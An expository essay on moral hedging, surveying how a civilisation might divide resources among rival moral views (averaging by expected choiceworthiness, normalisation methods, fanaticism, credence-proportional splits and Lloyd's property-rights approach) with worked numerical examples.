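# Moral hedging: dividing resources among rival moral views to guard against one decisive error

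## How one moral error could cost most of a good future, and four proposed safeguards

Moral hedging is a way of deciding what to do when one is unsure which moral view is correct. A moral view is any theory or outlook that ranks outcomes or acts as better or worse, such as utilitarianism, a religious ethic or the conviction that relieving suffering comes before everything else. Someone who hedges chooses an option that would not turn out very badly, whichever moral view is correct. The choice can be as small as what to eat for dinner, but philosophers who work on the long-run future are concerned with how a rich and peaceful civilisation should use everything it owns, when a mistake about what matters could waste most of it.

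Theologians argued over a version of this problem in the seventeenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Jansenists held that one should avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question late in the twentieth century, partly through the ethics of abortion, and Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) started the modern debate.

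### Uncertainty about morality and uncertainty about facts

Two people can agree on every fact about a chicken farm, including what the birds feel, and still disagree about whether running it is wrong. A person who finds both answers plausible and cannot settle on one is morally uncertain. Philosophers describe this uncertainty using credences, where a person's credence in a moral view is the probability she gives to that view being correct. She might have a credence of 70% that the birds' suffering matters morally and 30% that it does not. A better study of chicken brains need not change these credences, because her uncertainty is about morality.

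Hedging against uncertainty about facts is familiar and mostly uncontroversial. In an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. If a full cure is worth 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100, and B and C are equally likely to be the cure, then B and C each average 0, while A scores 90. The doctor should prescribe A, although she knows it is not the best drug. Advocates of moral hedging want to apply the same reasoning to morality, but this is harder than it looks, because the doctor's numbers all measure how well the patient does, whereas rival moral views disagree about what to measure.

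The obvious alternative to hedging is to act on the view one finds most probable and ignore the rest, a rule that Lockhart named My Favorite Theory. This can be reckless. Suppose a person has 49% credence that animals of some species have moral standing, and she can give a human being a very slight benefit by doing those animals massive harm. If her favourite theory gives the animals no weight, then under the rule she should do it. Another problem is how to count theories. Someone whose credence is spread over many slightly different theories may have less than 1% credence in her favourite, yet the rule would base every decision on it. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended the rule, rejected it in 2022 because following it over a series of choices can lead to a course that every theory the person takes seriously rates as worse in expectation than some available alternative.

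Some philosophers reject moral hedging altogether. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden hold, with variations, that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her beliefs about the facts, but not on her beliefs about the principles. Weatherson thinks that a person who hedges shows a fetish for rightness as such, when she should care about the people and animals her choice affects. Harman argues that if moral beliefs changed what one ought to do, moral ignorance would excuse wrongdoing, which she denies. Hedden objects that any rule for hedging has to compare the size of a loss on one moral view with its size on another, and he thinks nobody can make that comparison.

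Hedden's point is the most threatening of these for anyone dividing a civilisation's resources, since a division by credence and stakes needs some account of the stakes. The others seem to have less force in that setting because people who design institutions cannot consult the true moral principles directly. They have to rely on their beliefs, which may be wrong, so they cannot act on the advice to "follow the correct view".

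Philosophers who accept that moral uncertainty matters still disagree about how much practical advice follows from it. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that writers have so far drawn its lessons too simplistically. The encyclopedia's use of "moral hedging" could also cause confusion, because it means giving weight to the size of a possible moral mistake as well as its probability, and a rule can do that while still committing everything to one view. One such rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of the values that moral views give an option, weighted by credence in each view. Hedging in the stricter sense requires the result to be tolerable whichever view is correct.

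### The argument that one flaw can be decisive

How much protection is worth having depends on how much value a single error could lose. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that a decisive moral error, one that loses most of the value of the future, could happen even in a world without war or poverty where nearly everyone is content.

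They value futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is 1. They place other futures on the scale by comparing them with gambles between these two. For example, a guaranteed future has a value of 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A future is "mostly-great" if its value is at least 0.5 and "near-best" if it is at least 0.9.

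On this scale, the claim is strong. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they please on a restored Earth or beyond it, with minimal animal suffering. If this world falls below 0.5, a coin-flip between the best feasible future and extinction would be better. They admit that this does not seem intuitively obvious. They add that a person might think the gamble better and still think it wrong to impose on anyone.

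Population size gives the simplest example of how such a world could go wrong. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, only wellbeing above some positive threshold counts in a life's favour, and a life below the threshold makes the world worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a civilisation can support either 10,000 lives with a wellbeing of 2 each or 10 lives with a wellbeing of 100 each. On the total view, the large population is worth 20,000 and the small one 1,000, so choosing the small one loses 95% of the possible value. On a critical-level view with a threshold of 5, the large population is worth −30,000 and the small one 950. Either choice is therefore ruinous on one of the two views, yet the inhabitants would be happy and have no particular reason to notice.

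The treatment of digital minds has the same structure. If people own such minds as they own software today, the minds might suffer, or live far worse lives than they could have had. On some views, owning a being with moral status is wrong even if the being enjoys its work. But if digital minds had full rights, their populations could grow much faster than human ones, win most of the votes and come to control society. On views that place special importance on human values, almost everything worthwhile would then be lost.

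Moorhouse and MacAskill list many more candidates, from theories of wellbeing to the settlement of space, and conclude that there is "often no safe option" which most reasonable moral views would count as great. They also argue that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or comparable wrongs. These wrongs arose from prevailing moral beliefs, not from a shortage of resources, and were often not obvious even to the victims. This is decent evidence that serious moral error is common and that wealth alone does not correct it. It is weaker evidence about the share of value lost, because whether something "deeply flawed" is also "less than half as good as possible" depends on the scale one adopts.

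None of this requires objective moral facts. MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures* that someone who doubts such facts exist can read "the correct view" as the preferences she would have after an ideal process of reflection, and can worry that the future will depart from those. He also illustrates the stakes with rough numbers that he describes as close to his own views. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe this century is 80%, and a future without catastrophe would be worth 10% of the best feasible one, then removing all risk of catastrophe gains 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible gains 80% of the missing 90%, or 72%.

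### Value as a product of five factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one flaw could count for so much because the value of a future may work like a product rather than a sum. Happiness, freedom and diversity might each multiply the worth of the others, so a world of happy, free clones would fall far short of the ideal because it scores so low on diversity. They give the example of a world with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, which looks like a good world, but the single low score brings the product down to 0.021.

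Their toy model multiplies five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the mean value of a future is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. The median is much lower, at about 0.009, and even the 75th percentile is only about 0.034. The calculation treats the 99.9th percentile, about 0.48, as the best feasible future, though the formal definition uses the 99.99th. Only about 1.5% of futures in the model reach 0.24, half the value of that best feasible future.

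The result rests on several assumptions, and changing them one at a time shows which of them matter.

| How the five factors combine | Mean value | 99.9th percentile | Futures reaching half of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 0.03 | 0.48 | about 1.5% |
| Multiplied, all rising and falling together | 0.17 | nearly 1 | about 13% |
| Averaged, independent | 0.50 | 0.87 | about 69% |

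It is doubtful that the five factors are independent. A society that reasons well about population would probably reason well about digital minds too, and a society under a fanatic would get many things wrong at once. But even if the factors were perfectly correlated, some 87% of futures would fall short of mostly-great. The result depends far more on multiplying the factors than on their independence. Someone who thinks that goods mostly add up, so that a world with four of the five virtues keeps 80% of its value, should expect most futures to be mostly-great. The toy model cannot settle whether goods add or multiply, because it assumes that they multiply. It also assumes that each factor ranges from 0 to 1 and is spread evenly across that range. The random draws leave out people who try to find the best outcome and bring it about, and Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss their prospects in a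 separate essay.

One doubt comes from what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "easygoing liberalism", the view that abundance and freedom are roughly sufficient for a mostly-great future, whatever people then choose to do with them. They reply that few versions of this view hold up when stated precisely. Moorhouse was more guarded when he answered readers in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. He said that several hopeful positions, including one on which a person needs only her own "neck of the woods" to go well, may be less tenable than they look but are not totally doomed.

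Another participant in that thread objected that the essays assume by default that the future is better than nothing. The toy model does assume this, because it multiplies positive numbers and so can never produce a value below zero. On several moral views, however, a civilisation that spread suffering across many star systems would be far worse than an empty universe. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left such futures out to keep the argument focused, and did not think them very unlikely or safe to ignore.

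Another reader agreed that the target is narrow but disputed what follows from it. He compared society to a ship drifting through better and worse waters. He argued that the crew should improve the ship and head for a good region they can reliably reach, since an expedition to one tiny island will probably miss. His argument matters for hedging, which also gives up some chance of the very best result for the sake of a decent one. Moorhouse himself warned that a low score need not mean a bleak future. A world worth one part in a hundred thousand of the best feasible future could still hold more joy and discovery than all of human history so far.

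### Four safeguards

Four proposals recur for preventing one moral error from ruining a civilisation's whole future. A civilisation could divide its resources among rival moral views, so that each governs a share. It could decide by a moral parliament, in which each view has delegates in proportion to how likely it is thought to be right, and the delegates negotiate and vote. It could maintain many different communities, each free to live by its own values, in the hope that some get things right. Or it could postpone irreversible commitments and use the time to think. MacAskill combines elements of these in "viatopia", a state of society in which many moral views can flourish, many futures remain open and people make major decisions reflectively, without anyone having to know yet what the best future looks like.

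All of these can resemble political compromise, but the reasons for them are different. In a country where half the people are certain of one moral view and half are certain of another, the two sides might split the land to avoid a war. They wouldn't be hedging, because neither side thinks the other could be right, and the split would reflect how much damage each could do. If everyone in the country were instead 50% confident in each view, there would be nobody to appease, but the citizens would still have a reason to give something to both views, based on their credences and what is at stake under each view. Actual societies will usually have both motives at once. Which one dominates matters most for a view with no powerful adherents, which would get nothing from a compromise made to avoid conflict but may deserve a substantial share under hedging.

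Moral hedging also differs from insurance against factual risks. A farmer who insures against hail will find out whether it hailed, and the insurer will pay in money, which is what the farmer stood to lose. But a civilisation that has adopted the wrong population ethics may never find out. Its members could even engineer their own preferences, and those of their offspring, to be satisfied with mediocre circumstances. A moral hedge has to protect them beforehand, because no later event will trigger a payout.

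### Three moral views with numbers

Whether any of the safeguards works depends on what is good according to the rival views. The three-view case is a small numerical example for checking this. A civilisation divides a fixed stock of resources among three moral views. The shares are x_L for the linear view, x_S for the satiable view and x_N for the suffering-focused view. They add up to at most 100%, and any remainder is unused. On every view, the outcome in which nobody uses any of the resources has a value of zero.

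The linear view has a credence of 50%. On this view, twice the resources are twice as good, without limit. The value of the world is x_L, and whatever the other two views do with their shares has no value. The satiable view has a credence of 30% and can be fully satisfied by something modest, such as one secure and flourishing homeland. For simplicity, its value rises in a straight line until x_S is 1%, where it reaches its maximum of 1. The suffering-focused view has a credence of 20%, and on this view the value of the world is x_N minus w times x_L. Its own relief projects count as good, and the vast populations that the linear view would create count as harmful because some of their members will suffer. The harm weight w is how bad a unit of the linear view's resource use is on the suffering-focused view, relative to the good of a unit of its own, and w is 3 unless stated otherwise.

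| Moral view | Credence | Value it gives the world | Everything to linear | Everything to satiable | Everything to suffering-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | x_L | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Satiable | 30% | 100 × x_S, but never above 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Suffering-focused | 20% | x_N − w × x_L | −3 | 0 | 1 |

The numbers are illustrative. The credences of 50, 30 and 20% don't come from any survey or argument, and a satiable view might need much more or much less than 1%. In draft work, MacAskill personally estimates that under moral uncertainty, bads like suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods like happiness. This ratio differs from w, which also depends on how much suffering the linear view's projects would contain. Scores in different rows also have no common unit. A loss of 3 on the suffering-focused view is three times what that view could gain from holding all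 the resources, but that doesn't yet establish how it compares with a gain of 1 on the linear view.

A civilisation that follows its favourite theory gives everything to the linear view. It then has a 50% chance of a perfect result, a 30% chance of having achieved nothing and a 20% chance of having done much worse than nothing. No other division is mostly-great on every view either. The linear view reaches 0.5 only if it receives at least half of all resources, and giving it half leaves the suffering-focused view at 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, even if that view receives the whole of the other half. The suffering-focused view reaches 0.5 only if the linear view receives at most 12.5%.

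## Comparing losses across rival moral views

Every division in the three-view case means a serious loss on at least one view, so someone who wants to limit the worst loss has to say which loss is worst. Giving everything to the linear view means a loss of 4 on the suffering-focused view, and giving everything to the suffering-focused view means a loss of 1 on the linear view. Without a common unit, we can't tell whether the loss of 4 is worse than the loss of 1.

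### Averaging across views

The most prominent rule for deciding under moral uncertainty takes a common unit for granted. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a moral view, its choiceworthiness. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is then

EC(A) = p₁ × v₁(A) + p₂ × v₂(A) + … + pₙ × vₙ(A)

where p₁ is the person's credence in the first view, v₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that view, and so on through all n views. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total.

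Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives the example of a lie that would avoid trivial awkwardness. A person has a credence of one third in Kantian ethics, on which lying is a grave wrong, and two thirds in utilitarianism, on which this lie is slightly better than the truth. Suppose telling the truth scores 10 on the Kantian view and 1 on the utilitarian one, while lying scores −100 and 2. The expected choiceworthiness of telling the truth is then 4 and that of lying is −32, so she should tell the truth, although she thinks lying is probably right.

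The main argument for the rule is an analogy with uncertainty about facts. People who average over possible outcomes do so whether they are uncertain about biology, history or the weather, and it would be arbitrary to make an exception for morality. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) defend the rule only for cases where every view measures how much better one option is than another and those measures can be compared across views.

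Sometimes the rule recommends a hedge. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who is 50% confident that chimpanzee welfare matters and has three options. The first is fine if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, the second is the reverse, and the third is slightly wrong either way. If "fine" is 0, "slightly wrong" is −10 and "extremely wrong" is −100, the first two options average −50 and the third −10. The person should therefore choose the third, just as Jackson's doctor should prescribe drug A. Hedging is best here because the compromise is nearly as good as the best option on each view.

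### Why moral views have no shared unit

A moral view that ranks gambles consistently contains information about how much better some options are than others, as well as their order. It can imply that the gap between options A and B is twice the gap between C and D. But doubling all the numbers that represent the view, or adding seven to each, changes none of its rankings. The view doesn't determine which set of numbers is correct, so two views taken separately don't determine how many units of one are worth a unit of the other.

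Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, give an example from population ethics in which a policy would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the number of people. Adopting the policy is wrong if only average wellbeing matters, but rejecting it is wrong if total wellbeing matters, because the total would double. It is hard to know how to begin working out which wrong is greater.

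Finding something that two moral views agree on doesn't give them a common measure, as MacAskill and colleagues show. Utilitarians and prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, agree that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one. Suppose a drug gives each patient nine more years, and on the prioritarian view the value of a life is the square root of its length. For patients aged 16, saving one more of them adds 9 on the utilitarian view and 1 on the prioritarian view (√25 − √16), so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. For patients aged 64, it adds 9 and about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals almost 17 utilitarian ones. The measure therefore changes with each pair of patients used to set it.

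### Fixing the best and worst, or the variance

Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every view, and the worst as equally bad. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, options A, B and C score 10, 9 and 0 on one view and 0, 90 and 100 on another, with 50% credence in each view. Without adjustment, C has the highest average score, at 50 to B's 49.5. Dividing the second view's scores by ten makes both views run from 0 to 10, and B then has the highest average, at 9 to 5 for each of the others.

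Andrew Sepielli objected that equating the best and worst options across moral views is arbitrary, since one could just as well equate the distance from the average option to the best one. A worse problem is that the method uses only the extremes. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a woman with 99% credence in a utilitarian view on which nothing is better than saving ten billion lives and nothing is worse than forcing ten billion people to live in agony. Her other 1% is in an absolutist view that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, and forbids lying. She could save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. If the extremes are equated across all possible decisions, a lie is as bad on the absolutist view as those ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Under this method she must therefore not lie, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

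Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to give every view the same variance, the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. They do this by dividing each view's values by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If half of all options score 0 on a view and half score 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the range becomes 2. If one option in a hundred scores 0, one scores 1 and the rest score 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the range becomes about 14. The gap between the absolutist's two categories therefore counts for much less than the gap between the utilitarian's rare extremes.

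The principle behind this is that views with equal credence should have "equal say" over decisions in general. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define equal say precisely in two ways. They prove that the variance method meets reasonable conditions under both definitions, while each rival they consider does so under at most one. Their conclusion, which they call tentative, leaves open which options to count. If one counts only those available in the decision at hand, the method can favour A over B, B over C and C over A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend counting all the decisions a person might face, weighted by prior probability. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their own account can produce such cycles.

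Giving theories equal say is also a strange ideal when the aim is to find the truth, since it is hard to see how anyone could be unfair to a theory. MacAskill and colleagues concede this, and recommend the method only where there is no fact about how two views compare. In that situation, a neutral procedure seems better than an exchange rate with a hidden bias towards one view.

### A universal scale and shared principles

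Where such facts exist, MacAskill and colleagues explain them by a scale of choiceworthiness that is independent of any particular view. Two views can then agree on every ranking and every explanation but differ in how much is at stake. If everything matters ten times as much on the second view, they call the second view an amplification of the first. The proposal would make the averages meaningful but gives little help in finding them. Baker points out that a view and its amplifications are equally simple, explain the same things and recommend the same acts, which leaves only raw intuition for choosing between them.

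Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, proposes a more modest method for comparing views that share a judgement. His character Clara is certain that pleasure is good and how good it is, but she doubts whether beauty has value of its own. He defines an aestheton as the amount of beauty that is worth exactly one unit of pleasure on the view that beauty does have such value. If Clara's credence in the pleasure-only view is p, the expected value of an option is its units of pleasure plus (1 − p) times its aesthetons. With p at 70%, an option with 4 units of pleasure and 30 aesthetons scores 13 and beats one with 10 units of pleasure alone. The comparison needs no outside scale because both views contain the same judgement about pleasure.

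Even partial agreement can be useful. Tarsney considers someone who is unsure whether people below a threshold of wellbeing deserve double weight. She may not know whether this means giving the badly off more weight or everyone else less, but either way a benefit to the badly off counts for between one and two times what it does on the ordinary utilitarian view. That range is narrow enough to settle many decisions. But Tarsney concedes that groups of views with enough in common might be few and small.

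The linear and suffering-focused views might form such a group. If suffering is equally bad on both, and they differ only over what could make up for it, then the size of the −3 depends on a factual question: how much suffering the linear view's vast populations would contain. The satiable view, with its secure homeland, does not obviously fit this comparison.

### The case that no comparison exists

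Several philosophers, including James Hudson, Edward Gracely, and Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, argue that comparisons between moral views are never possible, and John Broome thinks they rarely are. Tarsney illustrates their challenge with a choice between killing one person and letting five die. Someone divided between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing could hedge by killing one person only if it would save at least seven. But nothing in either view supports seven over six or twelve, and it is hard to imagine what else would.

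Tarsney grants that this case may have no answer, but denies that it discredits hedging in general, because incomparability also arises without moral uncertainty. A person might hold a single moral view on which duties to family and to country cannot be weighed against each other, and nobody concludes from this that investors should stop calculating expected returns. He suggests hedging within each group of comparable views and using some other method, such as a best guess, between groups. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects all hedging, but it is less useful to a civilisation dividing its resources, because its hardest choices are likely to fall between groups.

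Côté (2023) raises a more sweeping objection in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*. He argues that, on very minimal definitions of a moral theory, expected choiceworthiness is undefined, and that any theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results. If he is right, the rivals of averaging produce such results too, so his argument gives no reason to return to one's favourite theory.

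### A safe option and an ambitious one

Moorhouse and MacAskill test how much depends on the choice of scale, using three kinds of utilitarian view, each with a credence of one third. On the first, value has no upper or lower limit. On the second, it has both. On the third, it has only an upper limit, so there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad it can be.

| Outcome | No limits | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
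|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future.

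In the table, the distance from extinction to the best future is the same on every view. On this scale, the safety-focused option averages 0.53 and the upside-focused option averages −333, almost entirely because of the −10,000. If the distance from the worst future to the best is made equal instead, the values in the third column shrink about ten-thousandfold and the upside-focused option has the higher average.

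Moorhouse and MacAskill also try comparing the views in pairs. Bad things are equally bad on the first and third views, so the worst future should be −10,000 on both. That makes the best future worth 10,000 on the first view, which has no limits. Good futures are equally good on the second and third views, so the best future stays at 1 on both. The upside-focused option then wins by a factor of ten.

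| What is equal across the views | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 | Safety |
| Worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 | Upside |
| Worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 | Upside |
| Shared judgements, pair by pair | 167 | 1,667 | Upside |
| Variance | slightly ahead | slightly behind | Safety, narrowly |

The units differ from row to row, so values can be compared only within a row. The conclusion about the variance method comes from Moorhouse and MacAskill, because that method also requires a prior distribution over outcomes.

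They reject the first three methods because each depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the view without limits, the best feasible future became a billion times better. But if that future must still score 1, saving a thousand lives must score a billionth of what it did before. Someone using such a scale would have to all but ignore the view without limits in everyday decisions, purely because of a discovery about distant galaxies. This objection is convincing, and it should worry anyone who sets scales by best and worst cases.

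The two surviving methods disagree about which option is better. But on both, the distance from extinction to the best future is greatest on the view without limits. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore conclude only that this view should have the most influence, at least when every option is better than extinction.

### The three-view case on a common scale

The table for the three-view case is also scaled by best cases, because on each view the best possible division scores 1 and using nothing scores 0. If we accept that as a common scale for now, we can average the scores across views. The 50/30/20 split scores 0.5 on the linear view, 1 on the satiable view and 0.2 − 1.5 = −1.3 on the suffering-focused view, so its expected choiceworthiness is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1.3) = 0.29.

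| Linear / satiable / suffering-focused share | Average with w = 3 | Average with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 0 / 1 / 99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99 / 1 / 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

With w = 3, following the favourite theory is worse than leaving everything unused. The best division gives 1% to the satiable view and 99% to the suffering-focused view, which has the lowest credence of the three. With w = 1, the 99% goes to the linear view instead.

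The reason lies in how much each use of resources adds to the average per unit, where a unit is the whole stock. Resources given to the satiable view add 30 per unit (0.3 × 100), far more than any other use, until it has its 1%, and nothing after that. Resources given to the suffering-focused view always add 0.2 per unit. Those given to the linear view add 0.5 for the good they do on that view, minus 0.2 × w for the harm they do on the suffering-focused view. The linear and suffering-focused views therefore add equal amounts when 0.5 − 0.2w = 0.2, or w = 1.5. A small change in w around that point moves nearly all of the civilisation's resources from one of these views to the other.

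Learning that the stock of resources was a billion times larger would do less damage here than in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example. The stakes on the linear and suffering-focused views would grow together, so the switch would stay at 1.5. The satiable view would need a far smaller share of the resources.

The exchange rate between the views matters much more. If the distance from worst to best has to be equal on every view, the suffering-focused view's values must be divided by 4, because they run from −3 to 1. A unit for the linear view then adds 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 to the average and a unit for the suffering-focused view adds only 0.05, so the linear view gets the 99% even with w = 3. Requiring equal variance has the same effect if all ways of dividing the whole stock count as equally likely. Horton and Ross's *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference* proposes that an option is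 permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to some permissible set of preferences. If more than one exchange rate were permissible, the civilisation might be free to choose either of these opposite results.

### Fanaticism

The suffering-focused view has only 20% credence and still gets 99% of the resources when w is 3. It could get the same share with much less credence if its stakes were higher. Suppose it has 0.1% credence, the linear view has 69.9% and the satiable view has 30%, and we multiply all the suffering-focused view's values by k. Each unit for the linear view now adds 0.699 − 0.003k, and each unit for the suffering-focused view adds 0.001k. Once k passes about 175, the suffering-focused view again gets 99% of the resources.

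Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if tiny probabilities of enormous stakes can dominate its verdicts. The standard example, Pascal's Mugging, involves uncertainty about facts rather than morality. A stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for a wallet, and someone who maximises expected value hands it over because the promise might be true. Infinite stakes make the problem worse, because if a person has some credence that an act is infinitely good and some that it is infinitely bad, the act's expected value is undefined, and this could be true of every act.

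MacAskill and colleagues reply that the best solution for uncertainty about facts will probably work for moral uncertainty too, but Baker doubts it. One solution is to put a ceiling on how much anything can be worth, but a morally uncertain person has to take seriously some views that reject such a ceiling. Another is to disregard possibilities that one knows to be false. That may deal with the mugger, but few people could claim to know that every high-stakes moral view is false. Accepting fanaticism is also unattractive, since it would make research into the most extreme moral claims, including religious ones, a top priority.

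Normalising by variance prevents this kind of fanaticism, because multiplying a view's values by 175 also multiplies their standard deviation by 175, and the two cancel out. Baker objects that it discards real differences in stakes along with inflated ones. He imagines someone divided equally between Peter Singer's very demanding view of the duty to help the poor and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion whose main teaching is to take it easy. She should surely spend more on the poor than on bowling, but normalising gives both views the same influence. The problem is even starker in the three-view case, where the linear view would still get its 99% if w were a million, under either worst-to-best or variance scaling.

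None of these adjustments spreads the resources more evenly. Each extra unit given to the linear or the suffering-focused view raises the average by a constant amount, so the average is highest when whichever view adds more per unit gets the whole 99%. A new exchange rate can change which view that is, but an even split between the two never does better, and it ties only at w = 1.5. With w = 3, the division with the highest average is worth 1 on the satiable view, 0.99 on the suffering-focused view and 0 on the linear view, in which the civilisation has 50% credence. To rule out such a result, the civilisation would need a rule that is averse to moral risk, or one that replaces averaging with something else, such as bargaining between the views or fixed shares.

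## Splitting resources in proportion to credence

The simplest way to set the shares is to match them to one's credences. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) state the rule that a person with x% credence in a moral view should use x% of all her resources as that view recommends. They call this rule proportionality, and the division it produces is a credence-proportional split. In the three-view case, this is the 50/30/20 split. A view "recommends" every use of resources that it permits, so the person may choose among them if there are several.

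### Torn Up

In a case that Kaczmarek and colleagues call Torn Up, Jane intends to give away her fortune but, after long deliberation, still cannot decide between two moral views. On one view, she should give all of it to a programme that provides deworming pills to distant children, and on the other, to local soup kitchens. She is sure that supporting anything less than the best cause is wrong. Kaczmarek and colleagues think Jane should divide the money in proportion to her credences, and they suspect that many people would agree.

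If Jane divides her fortune, she is certain to do something wrong, since on each view she should give all of it to one cause. Jackson's doctor accepts a similar certainty when she prescribes a drug that she knows is not the best. To see what Jane gains by dividing it, suppose, as Kaczmarek and colleagues do, that she has 60% credence in the deworming view and 40% in the soup-kitchen view. On each view, a dollar for the favoured cause does five times as much good as a dollar for the other. If her fortune is 100 units, the results are as follows.

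| Jane's donation | Value on the deworming view | Value on the soup-kitchen view | Average, weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to deworming | 500 | 100 | 340 |
| 60 to deworming, 40 to soup kitchens | 340 | 260 | 308 |
| All to soup kitchens | 100 | 500 | 260 |

Compared with giving everything to deworming, the split lowers the average by about 9% but raises the worse of the two possible results from 100 to 260. Someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness would reject the split, because every dollar moved to deworming raises the average. Maximising the average leads to a credence-proportional split only by coincidence, for example if the returns to each cause diminish at exactly the right rate.

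Kaczmarek and colleagues point out two features of Torn Up that make splitting attractive. Soup kitchens neither help nor hinder deworming, and on both views this gift matters a great deal compared with Jane's other decisions. The three-view case lacks the first feature, because the linear view's projects are harmful according to the suffering-focused view.

It is also unclear how far to trust the intuition. Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, mentions an awkward parallel from personal finance. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into stocks. In some experiments, people also divide resources in proportion to probabilities when they are uncertain only about facts. These habits look like biases, and the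 wish to split Jane's fortune could be another. Lloyd answers that his intuition about the moral case survives reflection much better than any he has about the factual cases, but this won't persuade anyone who doesn't share it.

He has a better argument against treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike. Someone who bets on a die thousands of times can expect good and bad luck to even out, which is one reason to maximise the average. Moral errors don't even out, because a moral view that is wrong about one choice is wrong about every other choice of exactly the same type. A civilisation that acts on such a view a million times has in effect placed one bet. This is a good reason to doubt the analogy that supports averaging, but it doesn't show that shares should equal credences, since an equal split between views would also avoid placing everything on one bet.

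### Property rights for moral views

Lloyd's theory explains where the shares come from and when to depart from them. He asks the uncertain person to imagine an economy in which each moral view has an owner, who is certain that the view is true and ranks outcomes exactly as it does. The person should do whatever the owners would do between them.

Each owner starts with a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that owner's view. In Lloyd's main example, an investment banker has 60% credence in a view that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours climate change charities, so the two owners receive 60% and 40% of her donations budget. The shares can include working time as well as money. An owner who thinks the world mostly needs more climate research could then buy working hours from an owner who would rather have money to donate.

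Owners may use their endowments in any way the person herself could. The banker's two owners have nothing to offer each other, so each funds her own favourite cause, and the banker should donate 60/40. Resources are therefore split in proportion to credence when no deal is available.

The owners of the shares can often both gain by making a deal. Suppose a person has 100 units to spend on goods X, Y and Z, and 50% credence in each of two views. On the first view, each unit of X is worth 10, each unit of Y 9 and each unit of Z −10. On the second, X is worth −10, Y 9 and Z 10. If the owners of the two 50-unit shares act separately, one buys only X and the other only Z, and the result is worth 0 on both views. If they agree to buy only Y, the result is worth 900 on both. Lloyd's theory recommends buying only Y, although neither view ranks it first.

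When several deals would leave everyone better off, the theory needs a rule for choosing one. Lloyd considers only deals that leave no owner worse off than no deal would, and that can't be improved for one owner without making another worse off. He measures an owner's satisfaction with a deal by the fraction of these deals that she doesn't prefer to it, and selects the deal that makes the least satisfied owner as satisfied as possible. The rule needs only rankings, so it works even for moral views that don't specify how much better one outcome is than another. Lloyd adopts it tentatively, and a later, related theory by Kaczmarek and colleagues instead chooses between deals using a formula from the mathematician John Nash.

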